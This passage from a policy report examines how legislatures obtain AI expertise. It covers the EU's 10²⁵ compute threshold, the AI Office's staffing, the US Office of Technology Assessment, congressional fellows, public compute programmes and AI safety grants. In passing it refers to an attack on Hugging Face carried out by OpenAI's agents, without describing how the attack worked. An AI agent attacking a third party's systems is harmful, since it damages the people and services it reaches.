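6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

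which is 3.6 times the Act's limit. With the same text, a model of about 111 billion parameters would sit right on it. The rule covers only the main stage of training, whereas the Act counts the cumulative total, so a developer just under the line by this formula could be over it once it adds the later stages.

The trouble with the line is that developers keep learning to do more with less. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

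C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and would fall below 10²⁵ after log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or roughly fifteen months. A developer could then train a model with that capability without triggering the presumption. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the capability would stay above the threshold for about 25 months. In either case, a threshold set in a statute could be out of date before a legislature had finished amending it.

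Outsiders may also misjudge how much compute a model took to train. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations, and wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A model under 10²⁶ can still be well over 10²⁵, so the EU's threshold may cover models that California's, at 10²⁶, would not. An official who relied on public estimates might put a model on the wrong side of either threshold, but the AI Office can at least demand the actual figure.

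### Who can move the line

The Commission can change the threshold without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, which is secondary legislation made under a power granted by Parliament and the member states. Either of them can block the change within three months, or six if one asks for an extension. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would improve about 2.4 times during a six-month wait, so the Commission would need to anticipate that progress when setting the threshold. The 2026 amendment kept this arrangement.

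Choosing a better threshold requires deciding what it is for, then doing a good deal of research. In its 2024 explanation, the Commission says the threshold should single out the most advanced models. That aim could require raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper and more companies pass 10²⁵. A legislator worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, would want to lower it as building a model that poses that danger takes less computing, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

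Researchers would then need to know the true training compute of many models, including some below the threshold, and have results from equally thorough tests of each. Suppose 20 models are above 10²⁵ operations and four of them have a dangerous capability, as do two smaller models. The threshold covers four of the six dangerous models and also puts extra duties on the developers of 16 others. Lowering it would cover the remaining two, but only a survey of the smaller models could show how many harmless ones it would also cover. The researchers would also have to measure the effects of later training and of computing power spent on each answer, which the six-times rule leaves out.

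The EU's arrangement is rather well suited to this job. The AI Office can get compute figures from developers where they bear on compliance, the Joint Research Centre can work on methods, and the panel can point to models that the threshold missed. The Commission can also designate individual models that fall below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset as well as compute. Individual decisions don't go out of date as a fixed number does, but each one takes staff time and can be challenged by the company.

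### Do companies tell an enforcer less?

Defenders of AISI's voluntary access worry that developers would tell an enforcer less. The US Federal Aviation Administration faced the same problem in the 1970s, when it invited pilots to report their own near misses. Pilots were likely to be wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could take away their licences, so the agency then had NASA run the scheme.

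Nobody has measured how large this effect is in AI, and the European evidence so far is mixed. Judging by Mätzler's account, dealings became more formal once the AI Office had its powers. But Virkkunen's explanation for leaving some developers out of the first requests gives companies a reason to talk early. The Act also rewards cooperation, since the Commission must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The office found the voluntary documents about the July incidents inadequate, so it is unclear how candid developers were to begin with.

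The office has also opened channels that don't depend on a company's goodwill. People who work with a developer and businesses that build products on its models can report violations in confidence. These channels might be more useful than another round of letters, particularly for problems that a company's managers would prefer to keep quiet.

Secrecy may be the more serious problem for lawmakers. The office must publish its decisions on AI products that break the rules, but it can use the information it collects in those investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. It also treats tips as confidential. Members of the European Parliament may therefore see little of what it knows when they want to write the next law. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*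 (高, 2026).

An enforcer's research is also more exposed to politics. Most of the major developers are American, and when the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. A finding that an American model is unsafe could set off a trade dispute. The panel's members are better placed to report such a finding plainly than officials whose superiors also deal with trade, although the Commission decides how to respond.

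### A law that came before its staff

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 and then had to recruit people to apply it. The panel's members took up their posts only two months before enforcement began. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that would evaluate models. The Commission gave a similar figure, 38, for its AI safety team. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

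The Commission buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into lots for risks such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. AISI's annual budget is several times as large. Contractors can build and run tests, but the office still needs people who can judge the quality of their work.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thinks the office should concentrate its staff on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible and is probably what a unit of this size can manage. It would leave less attention for models just under the threshold, where the falling cost of capability will cause problems first.

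The shortage is worse in the member states, which enforce most of the rules on AI products. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point would be. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason for postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as AI in recruitment. Many of these rules were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the Act gives risk controls a clear legal basis but depends on adequate institutions to work.

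Waiting for the staff before legislating would also have had drawbacks. Britain, which built its laboratory first, still has no frontier AI statute. A law with a start date also gives officials an argument for funding that they lack with a voluntary programme. The EU had two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of its first enforcement powers over models, but it could have used that time better.

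Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the clause provides no money by itself. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI products, but only after it has done the work of identifying them. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, and Soares reports that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

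## Who does research for the legislature itself?

AISI, CAISSI and the EU AI Office all answer to an executive branch. In 2026 a Commons committee waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting, and CAISSI has stopped publishing, so Congress has had nothing new to read from it. Legislators therefore have reason to want their own advisers. From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), whose record is probably still the best evidence of what such an agency can do and how it can fail.

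### Twelve politicians in charge

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because it was tired of depending on the president's experts. The executive branch proposed most new technology programmes and often employed the scientists who explained them to Congress. "We have to take a great deal on faith," the chairman of the House science committee said in a 1963 hearing, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history of the agency, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

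A board of six senators and six representatives governed OTA. Each party had three members from each chamber, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early.

An OTA study usually began with a request from a committee chair. OTA also wanted the consent of the committee's senior minority member, and the board then had to approve the study. *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) reports that a small staff team typically spent 18 to 24 months and about half a million dollars on a report. The team set up an advisory panel with people from several sides of the dispute, held workshops and sought outside reviews. The finished report laid out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending one. This annoyed a leading congressman, who wanted "clear strategic advice".

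OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for most of the agency's last decade. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) counted 190 employees just before OTA closed, but that figure may include temporary staff and contractors. OTA consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. It produced about 750 publications, including a few hundred book-length assessments.

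### Neutrality as a strategy

OTA was not neutral at first. Several board members placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 a Republican left the board complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage. When a senator threatened to halve the budget in response, Peterson replied that a credible organisation with half the budget would be better than one with twice the budget and no credibility. His successor, Jack Gibbons, kept OTA from taking firm positions on policy for more than a decade.

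In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber attributes this change to incentives, arguing that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. An adviser with one boss does well by helping that boss win. OTA had twelve bosses, half from each party, and dozens of committees as possible clients, so it stayed neutral to survive.

If Bimber is right, a research body for a legislature may stay neutral because both parties can hurt it. By contrast, the usual advice for a body inside the executive, such as CAISSI, is to put it out of politicians' reach. Bimber's argument also suggests that the board's equal split between the parties mattered more than the staff's personal virtues.

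But neutrality didn't win OTA many defenders. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes Bimber's observation that OTA's role was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as those of its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates what bills will cost, so members can't avoid its work. Bills could proceed without a report from OTA, which worked mainly with committee chairs, and many of the new members elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed.

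Some Republicans knew OTA and disliked it. In 1984 it had published a paper on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, written by one physicist under contract and without the usual advisory panel. The physicist concluded that the shield's chance of working as advertised was too remote to base national policy on. OTA's two later studies were more thorough and also pessimistic, so the physicist may well have been right. But skipping the panel had made it easier for critics to call the paper biased.

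After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. They also argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, conceded that OTA had "done a good job". A plan to shrink it to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service failed. OTA closed on 29 September 1995 after Congress removed its funding, but the statute that created it is still law.

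### From a polygraph study to a statute

OTA's supporters often cite its 1983 study of the polygraph, or lie detector. The Democratic chairman and the senior Republican of the House Government Operations Committee requested it that February. The Reagan administration was then preparing to use polygraphs much more widely on federal employees with access to secrets. OTA delivered the study in nine months, about half the usual time.

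For *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed existing studies rather than running experiments, and surveyed federal agencies, whose polygraph tests had risen from about 7,000 in 1973 to 23,000 in 1982. Its advisory panel included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade-union official and academic psychologists. The report gave no single verdict on whether the polygraph works, because the answer depends on how it is used. For investigations of particular crimes, OTA found meaningful evidence that the polygraph detected lies better than chance, but with substantial error rates. For screening employees, it found only four directly relevant studies, all with serious flaws, and concluded that the research did not establish the test's validity.

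Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stops most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff or job applicants. *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' report on the Senate version of the bill, quotes OTA's finding on screening. The bill also followed the study's distinction by banning pre-employment and random tests, which made up about 85% of private testing, while allowing tests after a specific loss or theft under strict conditions.

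The Senate committee had doubts even about the technique used mostly in criminal investigations, which had better evidence behind it than the usual screening test. It reported that, even at an "extraordinary" 95% accuracy, such tests would label 47 innocent people guilty in every 1,000 examined. The figure fits a group with 50 guilty people, since 5% of the other 950 is 47.5. The test would also catch 95% of the guilty, again 47.5, so half of those who failed would be innocent. Partly because of such errors, the bill barred employers from punishing anyone on the test result alone.

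Keiper says that Congress acted "in no small part" on OTA's findings. The quotation and the structure of the Senate bill support this to some extent. But there are several reasons to doubt that the study caused the law:

- Members had introduced almost 50 bills on private polygraph use since 1973, ten years before the study.
- The House Government Operations Committee had already found the evidence for polygraphs inadequate in 1965 and 1976.
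- Twelve states and the District of Columbia already banned most private employers from requiring or requesting the tests.
- Congress had other advisers. Liddicoat (1985), in *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry*, covered doubts about validity for the Congressional Research Service.
- The House passed a bill in 1987 that made exceptions by industry instead of by type of test, although it had had OTA's study for four years.

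The American Polygraph Association (1988), the examiners' trade body, attributed the act to more than 25 years of federal bills and hearings. OTA probably helped an existing campaign by giving it a respected source, and it may have influenced which tests the Senate chose to ban. Nothing in this record shows that the law would have failed without OTA. Stronger evidence would include drafts of the bill that changed after the drafters read the study.

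The act also exempts government employers, whose testing was the subject of the House committee's request to OTA. Senator Dan Quayle pointed out that it was odd to treat the same machine as unreliable for a shop but reliable for a defence contractor. He also distrusted the polygraph, but he voted against the bill because he thought hiring was a matter for the states and employers. Legislators can still disagree about who should regulate a test after good research has settled whether it works.

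### The advisers that legislatures have now

Congress gave part of OTA's job to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO did a trial assessment of biometric border controls in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, with 49 analysts and plans for 140. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 GAO technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, or about one a year. Once established, OTA published 20 to 30 reports a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment to Keep up with Science* counts 157 GAO reports over 16 years, but that figure includes all kinds of science and technology reports.

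In April 2025 GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. It found that developers' limited disclosure made it hard to estimate energy and water use or draw definite conclusions about several risks. GAO serves Congress and has long experience auditing federal agencies, but this gives it no special access to information inside private AI companies. GAO also publishes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents in September 2025.

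The Congressional Research Service is quicker and works more closely with individual members. Any member's office can ask it a question, and many of the answers are confidential. Its public work includes a June 2025 report comparing American and foreign approaches to regulating AI. The Service mostly explains and compares what others have found, which is often what a junior member's office needs.

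European parliaments set up their own offices while OTA still existed. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) specialises in four-page briefings, many of them written by doctoral students on placement. In January 2025 it published two on AI in mental healthcare. The Bundestag contracts out its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) to a research institute in Karlsruhe. TAB's full studies can take a couple of years, but it published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, within five months of the product's release. The European Parliament has a panel of members, STOA, which commissions studies mainly from outside researchers. Parliament's research service supports the panel and also writes shorter briefings, including the 2026 one on enforcing the AI Act.

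| Body | Who chooses the questions | Usual speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | Committee chairs, with the board's approval | 18 to 24 months | About 190 people and $22 million a year |
| GAO's technology team | Mainly committees, and laws that order a study | A year or more for an assessment | 49 analysts in 2019, with plans for 140 |
| Congressional Research Service | Any member or committee | Days to months | 543 employees in 2019, for all subjects |
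| POST, Britain | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | A few months | Small team, plus students on placement |
| TAB, Germany | The Bundestag's research committee | Months to about two years | Small team at a research institute |
| STOA, European Parliament | A panel of members | Months to more than a year | Small secretariat, plus contractors |

The 2019 staff figure for the Congressional Research Service comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. None of these bodies has a laboratory comparable to AISI's, so they can explain test results to a legislator but depend on others to produce them.

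Who chooses the questions matters almost as much as speed. A member of a small party can ask the Congressional Research Service about an unfashionable risk and get an answer, but could have asked OTA only through a committee chair or the board. That rule kept OTA's agenda manageable and bipartisan, but left most members with no particular reason to defend the agency.

### Experts on someone else's payroll

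Congressional offices fill some of the gap with fellows, who are experts on loan for a year or so. The oldest large programme brings in about three dozen scientists and engineers a year, and scientific societies pay for most of them. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes how Rush Holt, a physicist and former fellow of the programme, later won a seat in the House and spent ten years trying to revive OTA. Keiper complains that fellows are as busy as everyone else in the office and leave too soon for long-term analysis.

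Newer programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship place people with technical or AI policy backgrounds. Private donors pay for much of this. The funding became controversial in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics objected to the grant-maker's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They also feared that the fellows would draw attention from present harms such as discrimination to speculative catastrophes and to licensing rules that would suit the largest companies. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a group of AI fellows in the older programme.

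Defenders reply that the donors do not pick the individual fellows or tell them what to say, and that each office chooses its fellows and assigns their work. Without the fellows, an office might have nobody who understood the subject, and would then depend even more on lobbyists.

This answers the charge that donors control the fellows fairly well, but it answers Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy less well, because in that theory nobody needs to give instructions. A donor who pays for ten AI specialists and no housing specialists increases the time Congress spends on AI, even if all ten are fair. A donor can also influence the debate by funding a programme that attracts people with a certain view of AI's risks.

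Congress could pay for such posts itself. If a fellow cost $150,000 a year, 36 of them would cost $5.4 million, about a quarter of OTA's last full budget, not adjusted for inflation. Public money would remove the donors' influence over the subject but would not resolve Keiper's worry about short stays.

Members have also started to organise themselves. On 19 November 2026, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Whitesides' office, lists 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs, which makes 29 members, eight of them Republicans. The list includes Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who are working on a statute for CAISSI. Press reports gave the caucus 26 members in total, seven of them Republicans.

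The bipartisan AI safety caucus plans to draft and endorse bills, connect offices with outside experts, and call in developers, specialists and officials to brief members after a serious incident. Whitesides thinks most other House groups focus on educating members or on legislation within one party (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

Rapid briefings would meet a need, since GAO can't assess an incident in a week. But a House caucus has no budget or staff of its own, so it will have to rely on outside expertise. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the best-informed person at the briefing will often work for the company whose agents caused it. The caucus would learn more from these briefings if someone without a stake in the company prepared the questions.

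### Should Congress bring back OTA?

A revival also has support beyond the left. In *Bring in the Nerds*, written for a free-market think tank, Graves and Kosar (2018) argued for one on the grounds that legislators who do not understand a technology are more likely to panic and overregulate it. One of their examples is a 2016 Senate proposal on encryption, which security experts criticised as technically illiterate. They also noted that about 40% of congressional staff were under 24 and that few stayed long enough to become experts.

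The main argument against reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) now does its job. A revived OTA would need its own managers and have to compete for its own funding, and it might slow the growth of the team that Congress has been building at GAO since 2019. In a study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a science adviser's office. The academy did not evaluate a revived OTA, so its report is not evidence that GAO is the better choice. According to Physics Today, the academy heard differing opinions on whether GAO's work was as good as OTA's.

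OTA's old pace would be a serious handicap in AI. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold during an 18-month study and 34-fold during a two-year one. A report on what models can do would be out of date by the time it appeared, but one on who should be liable for an AI agent's actions, or how to design an inspection regime, would stay useful much longer. One former OTA employee said that the agency dealt with slow-building problems, the "termites in the basement", and left urgent ones to others. But OTA could work faster when the question was narrow, as it did in the polygraph study.

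Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Wilson Center that OTA gave a misleading impression that policy analysis can be free of value judgements, when somebody must always decide which effects to study. A board with equal numbers from both parties does not remove those judgements, but it forces the parties to agree on the question before anyone knows the answer. It is uncertain whether today's parties could still do this for AI, though the new caucus and the 29–0 committee vote on CAISSI's bill are mildly encouraging.

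OTA's legal powers may be more valuable for AI than its reports, which discussions of revival tend to focus on. Under the old statute, executive agencies must give OTA information when it asks, so it could request the evaluations that CAISSI no longer publishes. On paper, its board can also subpoena companies' documents by majority vote, a power that neither CAISSI nor AISI has. OTA apparently never used its subpoena power, and both companies and agencies would probably resist. The statute also forbids OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities, so it would have to hire others to test models unless Congress changed the law.

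Reviving OTA would require money, a new board and a new advisory council, but no new act. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. At OTA's old price, unadjusted for inflation, that would have paid for a dozen studies, with nothing left to run the office. The same amount might be enough for a small office that used its powers to get documents, wrote short papers on them and left longer assessments to GAO. Congress could instead give GAO's team a statutory mandate and a board like OTA's. This would probably be cheaper, and the team would probably be harder to abolish in a single budget vote, because members would find it much harder to close GAO, their auditor, than a small agency.

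## What do grants, public computers and shared scientific reports add?

Advisers such as GAO and POST can only explain research that already exists. A state can get more of it without building another AISI by giving university researchers time on public computers, funding their work with grants, or assessing the evidence jointly with other countries. Public computers cost the most, and governments have so far used them mainly for questions other than the risks of AI.

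### Who gets time on a public computer

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) connects researchers with computers, data and models that federal agencies and companies provide. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). NSF is now spending $35 million over five years on a centre to run the service and make the pilot permanent. That money pays for coordination and training. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that another $100 million is for regional computing hubs, initially ten.

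In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put NAIRR into law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call.

Applicants send NAIRR a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it. A committee then matches the successful projects to machines. Researchers must use their computing time within 12 months and make the results open, so a legislator's staff can read them. State, local and tribal agencies can also apply, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, so a state regulator could in principle run its own tests.

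Companies have some say in how the NAIRR Pilot allocates resources. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers, and every provider has a seat on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to be hidden from the companies, but that doesn't help someone who needs a company's model to study its faults. Companies can also withdraw, and by January 2026 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause".

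NAIRR's priorities have also changed. Its first call, in January 2024, sought work on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (Dillon, 2024, *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*). The topics in the NAIRR Pilot instructions included making models harder to attack. The current list still includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), security and trust, but most of it concerns AI as a tool for science.

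Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million and two supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 from Intel, according to the government's guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Cambridge has since added a third machine, Zenith, after a £36 million investment. *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (insideHPC, 2026) says the investment would increase the centre's power sixfold. The government wants AIRR to have 20 times its early-2025 capacity by 2030.

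*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a government-commissioned evaluation counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Capacity was sufficient during the period studied, but demand is starting to strain it, partly because a state venture fund also gives start-ups time on the machines. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. That is a reasonable measure for an industry ministry, but it does not show whether any of the work would help someone write a law.

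AIRR's largest recent competition, the *AI open access call*, offered up to 8 million chip-hours in 2026. Each applicant rates up to five rival proposals, under rules that stop applicants from improving their own chances by marking others down. The proposals then go into three tiers, and a lottery helps to decide between good ones when there isn't enough machine time for them all. A company or a minister would find it hard to steer this process, although officials make the final decision and can pause a project for urgent national needs. Officials also set the subjects, which included AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology, but not AI safety.

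California has not yet built its CalCompute cluster. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on existing computing infrastructure, the cost of building and running the cluster, and who should govern it. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the consortium was still preparing a statewide assessment. California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for the project, notes that the project takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

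### What a public machine can do

An Nvidia H100, a chip that much AI research has relied on since 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. A large training run might achieve 40% of that. So *n* chips running for *t* seconds do roughly

n × (4 × 10¹⁴) × t operations.

The table applies this to several public allocations and compares them with a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The first row uses a sample request that Michael and Middelkoop (2025) present as excellent in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. The request is for older A100 chips, which are about a third as fast.

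| Allocation | Operations | Share of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| Sample NAIRR project, 50,000 chip-hours | 2 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| Largest possible award in Britain's 2026 call, 1.4 million chip-hours | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| Everything in that call, 8 million chip-hours | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| NAIRR's 1,360 or so H100-class chips, for a year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| Isambard-AI, for a year | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 69% |

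A training run using all of Isambard-AI could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 53 days and reach 10²⁶ in about a year and a half. This is relatively close to the frontier, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 10²⁶.

But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival who started the day Isambard finished its year-and-a-half run would need only about a fourteenth as many operations for the same result. Developers also need chips for the many experiments that come before the final run. In 2024 the company xAI was already using 100,000 H100s, according to Stanford HAI, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

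The US government's Argonne National Laboratory has proposed a centre of that size. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that private investors would provide most of the money, with Nvidia as the anchor partner. If it goes ahead, the terms on which investors share the machine will matter as much as the number of chips.

### Safety research that doesn't need a frontier run

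Matching the companies' training runs would be a poor goal for most safety research anyway, because much of it runs or modifies a model that already exists. AISI's set of short cyber tasks, for example, uses at most 875 million tokens at the usual limit. At two operations per parameter for each token, an open model with 100 billion parameters needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 8.75 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations,

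or about 120 hours on one H100 at training efficiency. Generating text uses chips less efficiently. Even if it were ten times worse, the test would take 1,200 chip-hours, well within the 10,000 that AIRR's entry route offers (UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*).

With AISI's higher limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, the same test would take up to about 24,000 chip-hours. That is too much for the entry route but below the open call's minimum of 50,000, so a researcher would have to test three models to qualify for the open call.

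Several other kinds of research need even less computing. A team can train a hidden fault into a small model and see whether auditors find it. Interpretability researchers can study open models. Statisticians can work out how many attempts a test needs. In a laboratory trial that measures whether a chatbot helps novices with biology, most of the money goes to people and equipment. Public computers make a difference because, in 2024, academics who had any access to suitable chips typically had between one and eight. Even with eight, the sample NAIRR project would take about 260 days of non-stop computing.

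Some questions do need a frontier model. A danger may appear first in the most capable systems, and nobody outside the company can examine the inside of a closed model or watch its training. More public chips wouldn't give researchers that access. Open models are a partial substitute. The best trail closed ones by only some months, so a university can study the inner workings of models with fairly recent abilities, but not the latest.

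### Grants for research on AI's risks

AIRR's open call provides computer time but no money to pay the researchers who use it. AISI's main grant fund, the Alignment Project, pays outside researchers to work on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems do what people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, plus cloud computing for some. Applicants sent a short outline, and AISI then invited the most promising to submit a full proposal. The fund's topics range from interpretability to complexity theory and economics, which draws in academics who would not otherwise work on AI safety.

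In February 2026, AISI announced 60 projects in eight countries and said the fund had grown to £27 million. Even if the first round had used the whole fund, the average project would have received £450,000, enough to pay a few researchers for a couple of years.

Canada's institute, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all contribute to the fund. OpenAI gives £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Unlike the sponsor of a drug trial, OpenAI doesn't run the studies or own the results, so its influence is more likely to be on which subjects are studied. A company that wants to keep building advanced AI benefits from research into how to control it, but has little reason to pay for a study of whether a legislature should make the company stop. The British government can correct for this by funding such studies itself.

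AISI has two smaller funds. Its Systemic Safety Grants, of up to £200,000 each, pay for research on how AI affects the institutions and services society depends on, which is probably closer to what most committees ask about. The Challenge Fund put £5 million into work on safeguards, control and related problems, with the same limit per project.

It is too early to judge the Alignment Project by its results. The first projects have had less than a year, and a new theorem or training method may take several more years to affect how companies build models. A member of parliament with a bill next month would get more help from AISI's own testers or POST. Grants help later, when a law can require a safeguard because somebody has shown that it works, and when a committee can call a witness who understands the subject and has never worked for a developer.

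### AI as a tool for science

Governments often use "AI research" for both research about AI, including its dangers, and the use of AI to study something else, such as proteins or fusion. A grant for an AI model of fusion plasma may be excellent value, but legislators will learn very little from it about whether chatbots help people build weapons.

Nearly all the largest sums fund the use of AI as a tool. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to be spent on research awards, datasets and facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times the maximum Congress allowed CAISI for 2026. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, so some of it presumably replaces funding for other science.

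Britain also emphasizes using AI for science. The University of Cambridge describes Zenith as the country's largest "AI-for-science platform". This work can overlap with research on AI itself, since a scientist who relies on a model every day may discover faults that its developer missed. But it would be wrong to count the whole $5 billion as money for understanding AI.

American grants also face a problem of independence. In mid-July 2026, NSF was making new awards at a rate 39% below its usual pace, according to the University of California (2026), which depends on these grants and was asking members of Congress for help. Kovac reports that lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up grants. A proposed rule would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals get federal money. Kratsios said that too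 few grants now aim at groundbreaking ideas and that awards would still be based on merit. That may be true, but an appointee could turn down a study likely to embarrass the administration, and Congress would find it very hard to notice that the research was missing.

### How a shared report handles disagreement

A legislature without a laboratory or grant fund can still read the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led more than 100 experts who worked on the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated its advisers.

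Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line. This makes the summaries slow to produce and cautious, but a government can hardly disown a sentence it has approved. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, doesn't need anyone's approval. Where experts disagree, it describes the disagreement and leaves it open. For example, the 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. The report doesn't recommend policies, but a legislator can use it to check a witness's claim that "the science is settled".

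The report also identifies gaps in the evidence. The 2026 edition finds that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. It finds little systematic data on how common or severe many harms are, including crimes committed with AI-generated content, and limited evidence of how well safeguards work in practice. A government could address each gap with a grant or a reporting duty.

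The International AI Safety Report's main weakness is that it comes out slowly. The 2026 edition appeared in February, too early to cover Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April or the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Two short updates came out in autumn 2025, between the first two full editions, and a yearly report probably needs more of them.

The UN's scientific panel has broader political backing. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy, so its job is close to that of Bengio's report. Bengio is also a member of the panel, which should help to keep the two consistent, but a legislator who finds the same judgement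 in both should not count it as two independent opinions.

A third assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, appeared in November 2026. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led the project for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. They compared how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using six groups of indicators. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

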